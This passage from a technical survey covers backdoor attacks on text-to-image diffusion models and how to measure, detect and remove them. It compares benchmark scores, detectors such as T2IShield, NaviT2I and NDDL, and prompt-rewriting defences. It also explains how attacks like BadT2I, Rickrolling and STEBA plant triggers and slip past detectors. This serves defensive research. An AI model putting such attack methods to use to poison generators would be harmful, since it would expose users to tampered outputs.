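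A generator outputs pictures, and the same prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise $z$. The corresponding formula therefore averages over $n$ prompts and $m$ noise samples, and it needs a judge $J$ who decides whether each picture shows the target:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m J\big(G(p_i\oplus g,\,z_j)\big)$$

The judge can be a person, a classifier or a language model, and all of them make mistakes. Suppose a judge recognises the target in 90% of the pictures that show it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. A backdoor that works 80% of the time then has a measured ASR of 73%, and a model with no backdoor has one of 5%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the clean model's rate under the same judge.

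Attack success rate also depends on the sampler. BadDiffusion works with the ancestral sampler but mostly fails with DDIM, so its success rate applies to a particular combination of model and sampler. A generated image can show the attacker's target along with most of what the user asked for, whereas a wrong label replaces a classifier's entire answer. Evaluators have to measure how much of the request the image still satisfies, and whether images generated without the trigger have changed.

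### Classifier methods tried on generators

Many classifier defences rely on labels. For example, in trigger inversion, a defender searches for a small pattern that pushes every input towards the same label. A generator does not output labels, and its target may be a class of pictures that all look different, so the defender needs another sign of success. Elijah and its successors adapted trigger inversion to noise triggers by looking instead for a shift in the denoiser's output, or for images that resemble one another.

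Other methods had mixed results. Adversarial neuron pruning was too sensitive to its learning rate for Chou and colleagues to rely on it. TIJO, which reconstructs text and image triggers together, ranked backdoored image editors below clean ones. But when Pan and colleagues borrowed detectors of poisoned training data from classifier research, the detectors still worked, and did better on the generator's images than on the training set.

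Neuron activations can also reveal a trigger in a generator, but the denoiser runs many times per image, so the defender has to choose when to measure them. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) measures them only in the first sampling steps and looks for words that cause unusually large changes. It reports improving on the best earlier method by an average of 20%.

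### Five kinds of target

*BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that covers nine attacks and four defences, is the broadest attempt to measure attacks on image generators on a common scale. It sorts backdoor targets into five types, whereas classifiers have only one. The examples in the table come from attacks in earlier sections.

| Target type | Effect of the trigger | Example | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
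| Fixed image | One picture replaces the whole output | BadDiffusion's hat | Nothing |
| Image patch | A fixed picture covers part of the output | BadT2I's landscape photo in the corner | The scene outside the patch |
| Object replacement | One object takes another's place | A dog becomes a cat | The rest of the scene |
| Object addition | An extra object appears | A top hat on Einstein | Everything in the prompt |
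| Style | The look changes | A black and white photo | The objects and their arrangement |

Mean squared error (MSE) suits only the first type and, with care, the second. BadT2I's patch covers a sixteenth of a 512 by 512 pixel image, so an error averaged over the whole image would mostly reflect the scene around the patch. The tester has to compare the patch area alone.

Even when the target is a fixed image, ASR depends on how close an output must be to count as a success. *UIBDiffusion* (2024), an attack with triggers that are hard to see, defines ASR as the percentage of triggered noise samples that produce the target image, but this definition doesn't specify how close is close enough. Jiang and colleagues count an output as a success if its MSE is below a threshold, and use a classifier when the target is a class. Unlike an average error, a threshold can distinguish a model that always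 draws blurry hats from one that draws perfect hats half the time. But whether the blurry hats count as successes depends on how strict the threshold is.

*BackdoorDM* also describes the attacks' training with one loss, a weighted sum of a backdoor term and a utility term. For attacks on the denoiser, it amounts to

$$L=\lambda_b\,\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,\tilde c)-\tilde\epsilon\|^2+\lambda_u\,\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon'\|^2$$

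Symbols with a tilde refer to triggered examples, and $\epsilon'$ is the output the attacker wants on clean examples. BadDiffusion changes the noisy image $\tilde x_t$ and the target $\tilde\epsilon$. BadT2I's object version changes the caption vectors $\tilde c$ and takes both targets from a frozen copy of the model. Rickrolling has the same two-part structure but compares text vectors instead of noise predictions.

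The backdoor term corresponds to specificity and the other term to utility. Neither term by itself requires the model to keep the rest of a triggered prompt, so preservation has to be measured separately. Whether the model keeps the rest depends on the target the attacker chose for triggered examples. In BadT2I, a frozen copy of the model produces the target from a complete caption, so the target includes the rest of the scene. Rickrolling's whole-prompt version trains every triggered caption towards one fixed sentence, so the rest of the prompt is lost.

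### Scoring one prompt

The benchmark's judge is GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, which answers yes-or-no questions about an image. The answers give three scores: accuracy on clean prompts, ASR on triggered ones, and the preservation rate (PSR).

Suppose the prompt is "a dog sleeping on a red sofa beside a lamp", and the trigger should turn the dog into a cat. For ASR, the question is whether the picture contains a cat. For PSR, the questions might be whether there is a red sofa, whether there is a lamp, and whether an animal is asleep on the sofa. Nobody asks about the dog, because the attack is supposed to remove it. Three pictures could then score as follows:

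| Picture | Target present | Other content preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep on a red sofa, no lamp | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| A close-up of a cat's face | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| A dog asleep on a red sofa beside a lamp | No | 3 of 3 |

The ASR is 67% and the PSR is 56%. The third picture contributes most to the PSR, although the backdoor did nothing there. This is a weakness in the measure, because an attack that fails completely will get an excellent PSR.

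### Rankings that reverse

For object replacement, *BackdoorDM* compares five attacks. Its main results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it repeats the comparison on version 2.0.

| Attack | ASR, version 1.5 | PSR, version 1.5 | ASR, version 2.0 | PSR, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.7% | 8.5% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
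| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 52.6% | 76.6% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 4.4% | 63.9% |
| BadT2I, object version | 40.3% | 82.2% | 8.3% | 92.0% |

On version 1.5, Rickrolling has the highest ASR and the lowest PSR, while BadT2I has the lowest ASR and the second-highest PSR. The best attack depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who only cares about producing a cat would choose Rickrolling, while one who wants users to accept the picture as an answer to their prompt would choose EvilEdit. EvilEdit also took only 16.6 seconds and needed no training data.

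Rickrolling's PSR is low because its target in the benchmark was the fixed prompt "A photo of a cat", so every successful attack discards the sofa and the lamp by design. Its single-attribute version does much better in the benchmark's style tests.

Part of the reversal comes from failed attacks. On version 2.0, BadT2I almost never produced the target, and its PSR rose to 92.0%, the highest in the table. Its PSR on version 1.5 must also include many ordinary pictures in which the trigger had no effect. A rough correction is possible if failed attacks on both versions preserve 92% of the content. With $a$ for the ASR and $s$ for the share of content preserved in successful attacks only,

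$$\text{PSR}=a\,s+(1-a)\times 0.92$$

This gives $s$ of about 68% for BadT2I and 81% for EvilEdit. Their published scores differ by only 3 points, but the gap is probably closer to 13 among pictures that show the target. Reporting PSR separately for successful attacks would let the benchmark avoid this estimate.

Textual inversion's large gain in PSR on version 2.0 may not be real. Its two scores there, 67.7% and 67.1%, also appear for BadT2I's patch attack, identical to the second decimal place. Two unrelated attacks are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row may be a copying error.

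### Patches and styles

The ranking changes again with a different type of target. These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and accuracy is GPT-4o's score for images from clean prompts.

| Attack | Target type | Accuracy, no trigger | ASR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch | 84.5% | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BiBadDiff | Patch | 19.5% | 34.1% | 25.7% |
| BadT2I | Style | 84.8% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
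| Rickrolling, single attribute | Style | 86.2% | 96.3% | 65.9% |

BadT2I had the lowest ASR for object replacement but succeeded almost every time with a patch. A single score for BadT2I would hide this difference, which is a good reason for the benchmark to separate target types. The patch and object results also fit Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings. The style results are harder to explain this way, because a style change is also a change of meaning but succeeds nearly as often as the patch.

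BadT2I's PSR for patches is higher than its accuracy on clean prompts, even though the patch covers part of the scene. The two scores are evidently on different scales, perhaps because the questions differ in difficulty, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much content the trigger removes. To measure that, a tester would have to ask the same questions about images generated from the same prompts and starting noise, with and without the trigger.

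BiBadDiff did badly on every measure, with an FID of 105, but the benchmark is an unfavourable test for it because Pan and colleagues developed the attack on small datasets with only ten to fifteen classes. A model fine-tuned on ten kinds of object probably loses the ability to generate many others, which would explain the 19.5% accuracy. In their own tests, which used only prompts for those classes, the poison hardly changed the FID. Both results can be correct, because the poison did little damage beyond that of the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model was a poor general-purpose generator.

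### Why the scores differ from the original papers

Most of the attacks score differently in *BackdoorDM* than in the papers that introduced them, or in other independent tests.

| Attack and target | Earlier result | *BackdoorDM*, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit, object | Up to 100% | 61.1% |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 65.8% | 40.3% |
| BadT2I, style | 60% to 76% | 91.3% |
| Textual inversion, object | 93% to 100% | 88.7% |
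| DreamBooth, object | 44% to 100% | 51.3% |
| BiBadDiff, patch | 73.4% | 34.1% |

Developers have every reason to tune their attack until it works, but the attacks in a benchmark of nine can't each get that much tuning. This would explain lower scores in the benchmark, but BadT2I's style attack scored higher there than in its original paper, so the differences have other causes too.

Papers differ in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. Zhai and colleagues used specially trained classifiers, while Huang and colleagues used CLIP to classify each image as either the target's category or the trigger's. Under the CLIP rule, a distorted picture that shows neither object is still assigned to one of the two categories, and it counts as a success if it looks slightly more like the target. If GPT-4o is instead asked whether the picture contains a cat, it can answer no.

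The clearest example of how the judge affects the measured success rate is in *BackdoorDM*, which scores the same attack in two ways. An image classifier found BadT2I's replacement object in 24.8% of the triggered images, and GPT-4o found it in 40.3%. If neither judge had raised any false alarms, the classifier would have missed at least 38% of the successes. A classifier that must give each image a single label could plausibly miss that many, because it may label a small cat on a large sofa as a sofa. GPT-4o may also count false successes, such as an animal that is half dog and half cat. Human labels for the images on which the two disagree would show which judge is more accurate.

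The judge can't account for the whole gap, since both scores are below the original 65.8%. The training run, test prompts or settings must also have contributed. EvilEdit's drop is the hardest to explain, because SemBD's developers, who had no reason to overstate a rival method's success, also measured 100% for it on an older Stable Diffusion model.

Another likely cause is that the object comparison uses only one pair of objects, with a cat as the target. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DreamBooth's success varied widely with the object and the trigger, so one pair is a poor guide to the average, and DreamBooth might overtake EvilEdit on another pair. Generating more cat images would reduce the random error for that pair, but it wouldn't show how much results vary between pairs or between training runs. Lapid and Dubin's ControlNet results suggest that the variation between training runs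 can be large.

### What FID leaves out

FID is the usual evidence that a backdoor leaves clean images alone. With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the features of the real and generated images, it equals

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The FID formula doesn't include the prompts. If a model drew a perfect picture for every caption but returned the pictures in the wrong order, its FID wouldn't change, even though every user would get the wrong picture.

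Damage that affects only a few prompts also barely changes FID. If a share $p$ of the images shifts by a vector $\Delta$ in feature space, the mean shifts by $p\Delta$. If the two means were equal before, the first term of the formula rises by only $p^2\|\Delta\|^2$. When one image in a hundred shifts, this increase is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them did. The covariance term also changes, but so few images still contribute little to it. An average FID therefore can't rule out the damage near the target that SEMAD measures.

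Extra training can improve a model's images, as it probably did for BadDiffusion, so a better FID doesn't show that a backdoor is harmless. BiBadDiff's FID of 105 similarly reflects both the poison and training on a narrow dataset.

FID also depends on the reference images. Huang and colleagues compared images from backdoored models with images from the clean model, while others use real photographs. For an unchanged model, FID is near zero against the clean model's images, apart from random variation, but might be 15 or 25 against real photographs. FIDs from different papers therefore can't be used to rank the attacks.

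### What the CLIP score leaves out

The CLIP score does compare each image with its prompt, so it would fall if the pictures were in the wrong order. But it reduces the comparison to one similarity value, and a picture can gain or lose details without changing that value much. When Naseh and colleagues' backdoor made presidents bald, the CLIP score barely changed because the prompts didn't mention hair. Covert biases and advertisements are designed to fit the prompt, so a measure of that fit can miss them.

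Testers can instead compare triggered images with a description of the target, as Struppek and colleagues did. This works well when the target replaces the whole prompt, but when the trigger only swaps a dog for a cat in a crowded street, both descriptions are mostly about the street, so the score barely changes.

CLIP scores aren't comparable across papers because researchers use different versions of CLIP and different prompts. Clean models of the Stable Diffusion family average about 20 in one paper, 26 in another and 32 in a third. A ten-point difference between papers may therefore not be meaningful, even though a one-point drop within a paper can be.

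When an attack modifies the text encoder, testers have to use a clean copy to calculate the CLIP score. Many generators use CLIP's own text encoder, and Rickrolling replaces it with a backdoored copy. If a tester calculated the score with the backdoored copy, it would encode a triggered prompt as the target text, and the attacker's picture would appear to match the prompt.

### A language model as judge

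Using GPT-4o as the judge avoids several of these problems, because a tester can ask about the cat and the sofa separately. It can also score all five target types, so the benchmark doesn't need a new classifier for every target. But the scores reflect only what the tester asks about. In Guo and colleagues' example of a cat that becomes a zebra at feeding time, the picture may show a man holding out a saucer of milk to a zebra. The target and the man are both present, and the man is feeding an animal, so ASR and PSR are both perfect, however odd the scene looks.

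Each question also counts equally, so leaving out a lamp lowers the PSR as much as leaving out a sofa, even though the user might not notice that the lamp is missing.

Newer judges may also give different answers from GPT-4o to the same questions. If a later paper tests its attack with a newer judge but copies the older scores from the benchmark, any difference in scores could come from the judge as well as the attack. OpenAI may also withdraw GPT-4o, after which nobody could repeat the measurements exactly. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *BackdoorDM* refers more generally to a "multimodal large language model", which allows for other judges.

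Researchers can still check old verdicts if they are public. A page on the hosting site AlphaNeural, apparently a copy of the benchmark's model card, lists GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each method. A researcher with the logs and the images could have people review a sample of the verdicts, then run a new judge on the same images and measure how much the scores change.

Checks of this kind are becoming more common. Jang and colleagues, Naseh and colleagues, and the BadVideo paper all compared automatic judgments with human ones. For BadVideo's split messages on LaVie, volunteers found the target more often than the language model did, so the model was probably too strict.

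### Tests near the trigger and near the target

None of the benchmark's three scores covers prompts that almost contain the trigger. A backdoor whose trigger is "beautiful cat" could have a perfect ASR and still activate whenever someone types "beautiful". The model's accuracy on general clean prompts would look normal because few of them contain that word.

SemBD addressed this in 2026 by testing prompts with one part of the trigger's meaning missing. On SDXL, prompts without the subject activated the backdoor far more often than the main test had suggested. SEMAD, also from 2026, instead tests clean prompts close in meaning to the target, where an altered text encoder drifts most. For a backdoor that turns "beautiful cat" into a gun, SemBD's test would include "beautiful house" and SEMAD's would include "a photo of a pistol".

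A benchmark could add both sets of prompts without a new judge, because GPT-4o's questions apply to them unchanged. This would take little extra work, since 300 images are enough to measure a false activation rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Covering more objects and base models would take more work, because each new pair of objects needs its own backdoored model. EvilEdit takes seconds per pair, but BadT2I needs hours of training. Transformer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 should be the first base models added, because the benchmark's text-to-image scores are for versions 1.5 and 2.0, and DreamBooth's fall from 51.3% to 4.4% between those two shows that scores can transfer badly even to a closely related model.

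## Detecting and removing text triggers

An unknown text trigger is harder to search for than a noise trigger because prompts are made of separate words, which can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Most defences therefore screen each incoming prompt and leave the model unchanged. The defender typically has the suspect model and several hundred clean prompts, which can be used to learn how the model normally behaves.

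### Why most alarms can be false

Researchers usually test these detectors on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but in practice triggered prompts would be rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among a million prompts, it would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and wrongly flag 9,999 clean ones, so only about 1% of the flagged prompts would contain the trigger. To raise that share to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

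The usual measure, AUROC (given here in percent, where 50 is chance), doesn't depend on how rare triggers are. A high value means the detector ranks triggered prompts as more suspicious than clean ones, but the defender still has to choose a threshold without having seen a triggered prompt.

### Attention maps that become alike

T2IShield (ECCV 2024) compares the denoiser's attention maps for the different tokens of a prompt. For "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp", the three nouns normally have different maps. If a trigger makes the model draw a fixed picture of a hat, the image has no sofa or lamp for those words to match, and all the maps have much the same shape, an effect known as assimilation.

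In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues describe two versions of the method. FTT measures how far the maps have contracted towards one another. In outline, with $M_i$ for the map of token $i$ and $\bar M$ for the average of all $L$ maps, the measure is

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M_i-\bar M\|_F$$

A low value suggests a trigger. The other version, CDA, uses covariance matrices to compare finer correlations between the maps.

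If the trigger only turns the dog into a cat, the sofa and the lamp are still in the picture, and their maps still cover different areas. The dog's map now follows the outline of a cat, but it is no more similar to the sofa's map than before. A trigger that replaces only one object therefore leaves $F$ almost unchanged.

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* shows this difference in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the AUROC for each attack. UFID compares finished images, and NaviT2I, the paper's own method, measures activity inside the denoiser.

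| Attack | What the trigger changes | FTT | CDA | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 85.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Whole image | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| Rickrolling, single attribute | Style | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 48.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 |
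| Personalization | Object | 63.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
| EvilEdit | Object | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |

T2IShield collects cross-attention maps over all 50 sampling steps, which took 7.4 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A service could collect the maps while generating the requested image, but it would then detect the trigger only after the image was finished. The method also can't be applied directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5, because it needs maps from a U-Net, which that model doesn't have.

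### Disturbing the attention on purpose

Li and colleagues' own detector, SET, doesn't wait for an abnormal map to appear. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how much the output of the cross-attention layer changes:

$$R^\lambda=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V,\qquad D(\lambda)=\text{MSE}(R^\lambda,R^1)$$

Their two-token example shows why a backdoor can affect this change. If the tokens have scores $a$ and $b$, attention weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output changes near $\lambda=1$ at the rate

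$$p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

With $a=2$, $b=0$ and a difference of 1 between the values, the rate is 0.21. If a trigger raises $a$ to 6, the rate falls to 0.015 because the trigger's token already has nearly all the attention. If the backdoor instead triples the difference between the values, the rate rises to 0.63. The rate for a triggered prompt can therefore be lower or higher than for a clean one.

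For this reason SET looks for any unusual reaction. It uses five factors between 0.2 and 20, records the changes in several layers over the first five sampling steps, and trains a small network to map the results for 1,000 clean prompts into a compact sphere. SET flags a prompt as triggered if its results fall outside the sphere. Li and colleagues also prove that clean and triggered prompts can be told apart for factors close to 1, but they assume that the two groups differ in average sensitivity, which is what the proof would need to establish.

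SET was compared with other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. IBA attacks the text encoder, using sentence structure as its trigger, and is designed to leave few traces inside the model. The detector DAA-S tracks how attention to the end of the prompt changes during sampling. The figures are again AUROCs.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
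| T2IShield, CDA | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| DAA-S | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

CDA scores 5.5 on IBA, which means it almost always rates the triggered prompt as more normal than the clean one. Reversing the ranking would catch IBA but miss Rickrolling, so it wouldn't help a defender who doesn't know which attack was used.

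SET has the best average, but its threshold works less well than its ranking. Its accuracy was 65% for both EvilEdit and IBA, where guessing gives 50%. The EvilEdit test may also overstate the detectors' performance, because all the triggered prompts mentioned a cat, while the clean ones were a random sample of captions. The detectors could partly be picking up the difference between prompts about cats and prompts about other things. The NaviT2I paper avoided this by using only captions with cats for both groups.

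SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1 with 1,000 clean training prompts, 61.8 with 800 and 44.5 with 1,200. With other choices of sampling steps, it ranged from 14.3 to 68.3. If SET had found a stable difference, it shouldn't perform so much worse with 200 more clean examples. The settings probably suit the attacks in the test, and a defender facing an unknown attack has no triggered prompts to tune them on. Li and colleagues' main results don't include a running time. Five scaled runs and one normal run, at five steps each, would need about 30 calls to the denoiser, compared with 50 to generate an image.

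### Comparing outputs after a change to the prompt

UFID, presented at AAAI in 2025, needs no access to the model's weights. It slightly alters a prompt in several ways, generates an image from each version, and connects the images in a graph whose links are weighted by similarity, so the graph's density is in effect the average similarity. If the images stay similar even though the prompts differ, something other than the ordinary words seems to control the output.

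UFID works very well against VillanDiffusion, which always returns the same picture. It works less well against Rickrolling's whole-prompt version, whose target is a text, so the pictures still vary with the starting noise. When a backdoor only adds a patch or swaps an object, most of the scene still changes with the prompt, and UFID does little better than guessing. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it failed even against whole-prompt Rickrolling, with an AUROC of 48.3, because small changes to the prompt alter that model's pictures too much. UFID is also slow because it generates four images per prompt, which took 33 seconds in a test where T2IShield took 7.4.

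A defender can also disrupt a possible trigger by changing the prompt, without first determining whether it contains one. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), misspelling the trigger "beautiful car" as "beautful car" made the model generate a car instead of the dog produced by the backdoor. Such changes reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% in many cases.

The same group (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later found in *PEPPER* that small changes to the prompt often aren't enough. They tested an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen". Replacing words with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100%, and paraphrasing with a language model left it at 99%. The 2024 method, which combines synonyms, translation and spelling changes, reduced it to 32% as judged by GPT-4o, or 63% as judged by CLIP. It also damaged the images, with an FID of 85, probably because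 changing a letter can change which object the prompt describes, such as "pen" to "pan".

A backdoor also affects phrases that the text encoder places near the trigger, so a synonym may still activate it. PEPPER therefore uses a language model to replace words with others that are far from the original in meaning but would look similar in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". The language model also adds unobtrusive details, since many backdoors weaken in long prompts. For the trigger "mb pen", this reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less, with an FID of 38.

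The table shows how often attacks still succeeded on realistic captions under each defence, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack and trigger | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| Textual inversion, "beautiful car" | 48% | 37% | 0% |
| Textual inversion, "[V]" | 53% | 21% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 34% | 0% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 30% | 0% | 12% |
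| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95% | 0% | 73% |

PEPPER mostly fails on "latte coffee", the phrase an innocent user is most likely to type. Running UFID on the rewritten prompts reduced the success rate to 0%, or 9% as measured by CLIP. Chew and colleagues also report success rates of at most 5% for EvilEdit on these captions, but its success rate had already fallen to 0% without any defence, so this result doesn't show whether PEPPER works.

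Rewriting every prompt avoids false alarms but affects every user, and each request needs a call to a language model. An eight-billion-parameter open model worked nearly as well as GPT-4.1. With rewriting, the average FID on clean captions was higher than T2IShield's for most triggers, typically about 32 compared with 24. A sensible combination would rewrite only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm would give the user a slightly different picture instead of a refusal. Rewriting may not help against SemBD, whose trigger is a scene such as a cat chasing a butterfly, because a faithful rewrite has to describe the same scene.

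### Following the denoiser through its steps

NaviT2I rests on the observation that a prompt has most of its effect at the start of sampling. When its developers switched between a clean and a triggered prompt during generation, the image followed the one used in the early steps, even if the other was in use for longer. NaviT2I therefore runs only one step. It replaces each content word of the prompt $y$ in turn with padding to get $y_k$, and computes

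$$V_k=\frac{\delta(y,y_k)}{\|\tau(y)-\tau(y_k)\|_2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average change in neuron outputs, summed over the layers, and the denominator is the change in the prompt's vectors. A trigger word should change the denoiser's activity by a large amount relative to how much it changes those vectors. The prompt's score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the lowest three quarters of the $V_k$ values.

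An average caption has about six content words, so the method needs about seven denoiser calls per prompt, which took 1.2 seconds. Its average accuracy over eight attack settings was 89.3%, compared with 67.6% for CDA and 59.0% for UFID, but its accuracy on EvilEdit was only 71.7%. A sentence-long trigger spreads its effect over several words, which reduced the AUROC for BadT2I from 97.0 to 89.7.

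NaviT2I is far from practical use because its threshold would cause too many false alarms. It flags any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the clean average. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, it would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged prompts would contain one. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss many more triggers for attacks such as EvilEdit.

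Some backdoors have little effect in the first step. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that a DreamBooth backdoor disturbs the denoiser mainly in the middle or later steps. Their detector, TNC-Detect, compares the noise predictions of neighbouring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c),\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1,c)\big)$$

On clean prompts this difference follows a regular pattern, but a trigger makes it jump at certain steps. The defender calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the difference at each step from 500 clean prompts. TNC-Detect flags a prompt if the difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step, where $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. $k_t$ is larger at steps where the difference normally varies little, because small fluctuations there would otherwise cause false alarms.

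On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TNC-Detect had an average AUROC of 90.8 over five attacks, compared with 84.4 for NaviT2I on the same prompts. The two methods scored 81.3 and 65.8 on the DreamBooth backdoor, and 80.4 and 74.8 on EvilEdit. An outside auditor can run TNC-Detect without the model's weights if the company provides the noise predictions. Sampling produces these anyway, so the check adds little computation. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps per check, but this is probably the average step at which an alarm occurs, since a clean prompt has to pass every monitored step.

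Detection became much worse when the baseline was measured at a different guidance weight from the user's, so a service needs a separate set of clean measurements for each weight it allows. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade the detector. Detection accuracy fell, but the model's images also got worse, with and without the trigger.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, go further and train a network to predict how a clean generation continues. Their method, NDDL, summarises each step as a vector $r_t$ of measurements, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent and the predicted noise have changed. The network $G$ learns from clean prompts to predict the next vector:

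$$\hat r_{t+1}=r_t+G(r_t,t)$$

NDDL averages the squared prediction error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Suppose the network's own error is at most $\eta$ and the backdoor shifts a step by $\|\delta\|$. A clean step then has an error of at most $\eta$ and a triggered step has an error of at least $\|\delta\|-\eta$, so the method is guaranteed to separate them only if $\|\delta\|$ is greater than $2\eta$. A backdoor that changes sampling only slightly could stay below that limit.

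In the paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AUROC across five attacks ranged from 97.0 to 99.2 for NDDL and from 80.4 to 96.9 for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a Rickrolling backdoor, NDDL scored 92.7, NaviT2I 82.5 and UFID 40.1. NDDL also scored 91.7 on PixArt-α, another transformer. Evidence on transformers is still limited, and detection may depend on where the backdoor is. Rickrolling alters the text encoder, and NaviT2I detected it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in both papers that tested this. But when Wang and colleagues put a BadT2I backdoor into the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, NaviT2I's AUROC was 50.5, while TNC-Detect's was 83.0 for a single-character trigger and 92.1 for a sentence trigger.

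NDDL's scores can't be compared directly with those from other papers, because its test seems easier. In that test, T2IShield reached an AUROC of 85.8 for EvilEdit, but it scored between 36 and 58 in the three other comparisons. NaviT2I scored 95.5 for the same attack, compared with 69.7 on the same model in Wang and colleagues' tests, and 70.8 to 85.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the three other papers. The results also differ on which sampling steps matter. NDDL worked best in the middle of sampling and worst at the start, where NaviT2I takes its only measurement. The NDDL paper doesn't report a running time or a test against an attacker who tries to evade the method.

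### Backdoors that use more than they need

*STEDiff*, presented at ICLR in 2026, first examines the attack and reports that much of the fine-tuning used to plant a backdoor is redundant. The training gradients accumulate abnormally in certain parts of the network, so most of the other weights hardly matter, and only a limited number of time steps contribute much.

*STEDiff* uses these regularities for both attack and defence. Its attack, STEBA, plants a backdoor up to 15 times faster and with 82% less graphics memory. Its detector, STEDF, checks for the accumulation in the weights and for uneven behaviour across time steps, and reaches a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

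STEBA should be harder for STEDF to detect because it trains only what it needs, and the NDDL tests are consistent with this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, STEDF's AUROC was 99.4 for BadT2I and 98.1 for EvilEdit, but 89.6 for STEBA. On SDXL, it fell to 83.1 for STEBA and stayed above 96 for the other attacks.

### Removing the backdoor from the weights

A detector protects users only as long as somebody runs it. Two removal methods from 2025 change the model itself, but they assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Spatial attention unlearning compares the attention patterns of a prompt with and without the trigger and trains the model to forget the difference. The distillation method SKD-CAG uses the backdoored model as its own teacher. In simplified form, with $\epsilon_f$ for a frozen copy, $c$ for the clean prompt and $c_{tr}$ for the triggered one, it minimises

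$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{tr})-\epsilon_f(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

and aligns the cross-attention maps in the same way. This is BadT2I's style training in reverse, since the model learns to react to the triggered prompt as it already reacts to the clean one.

NDDL could supply the missing trigger. It replaces each word of a flagged prompt with words such as "the" or "of" and checks whether the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it recovered 98.8% of single-token triggers exactly, and 89.2% of sentence triggers. It is slow because every replacement needs another run, so trying nine substitutes for each word of a ten-word prompt would take 90 runs.

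Even with the right trigger, some damage is likely to survive. Any other trigger stays active because the training never includes it. The teacher is also the backdoored model, so the student copies whatever the attack did to outputs for clean prompts, such as the drift around the target that Chen and Zhu found. And if a backdoor has overwritten a word altogether, so that "dog" always gives a zebra, the teacher's outputs for "dog" can't be used to restore the word's original meaning.

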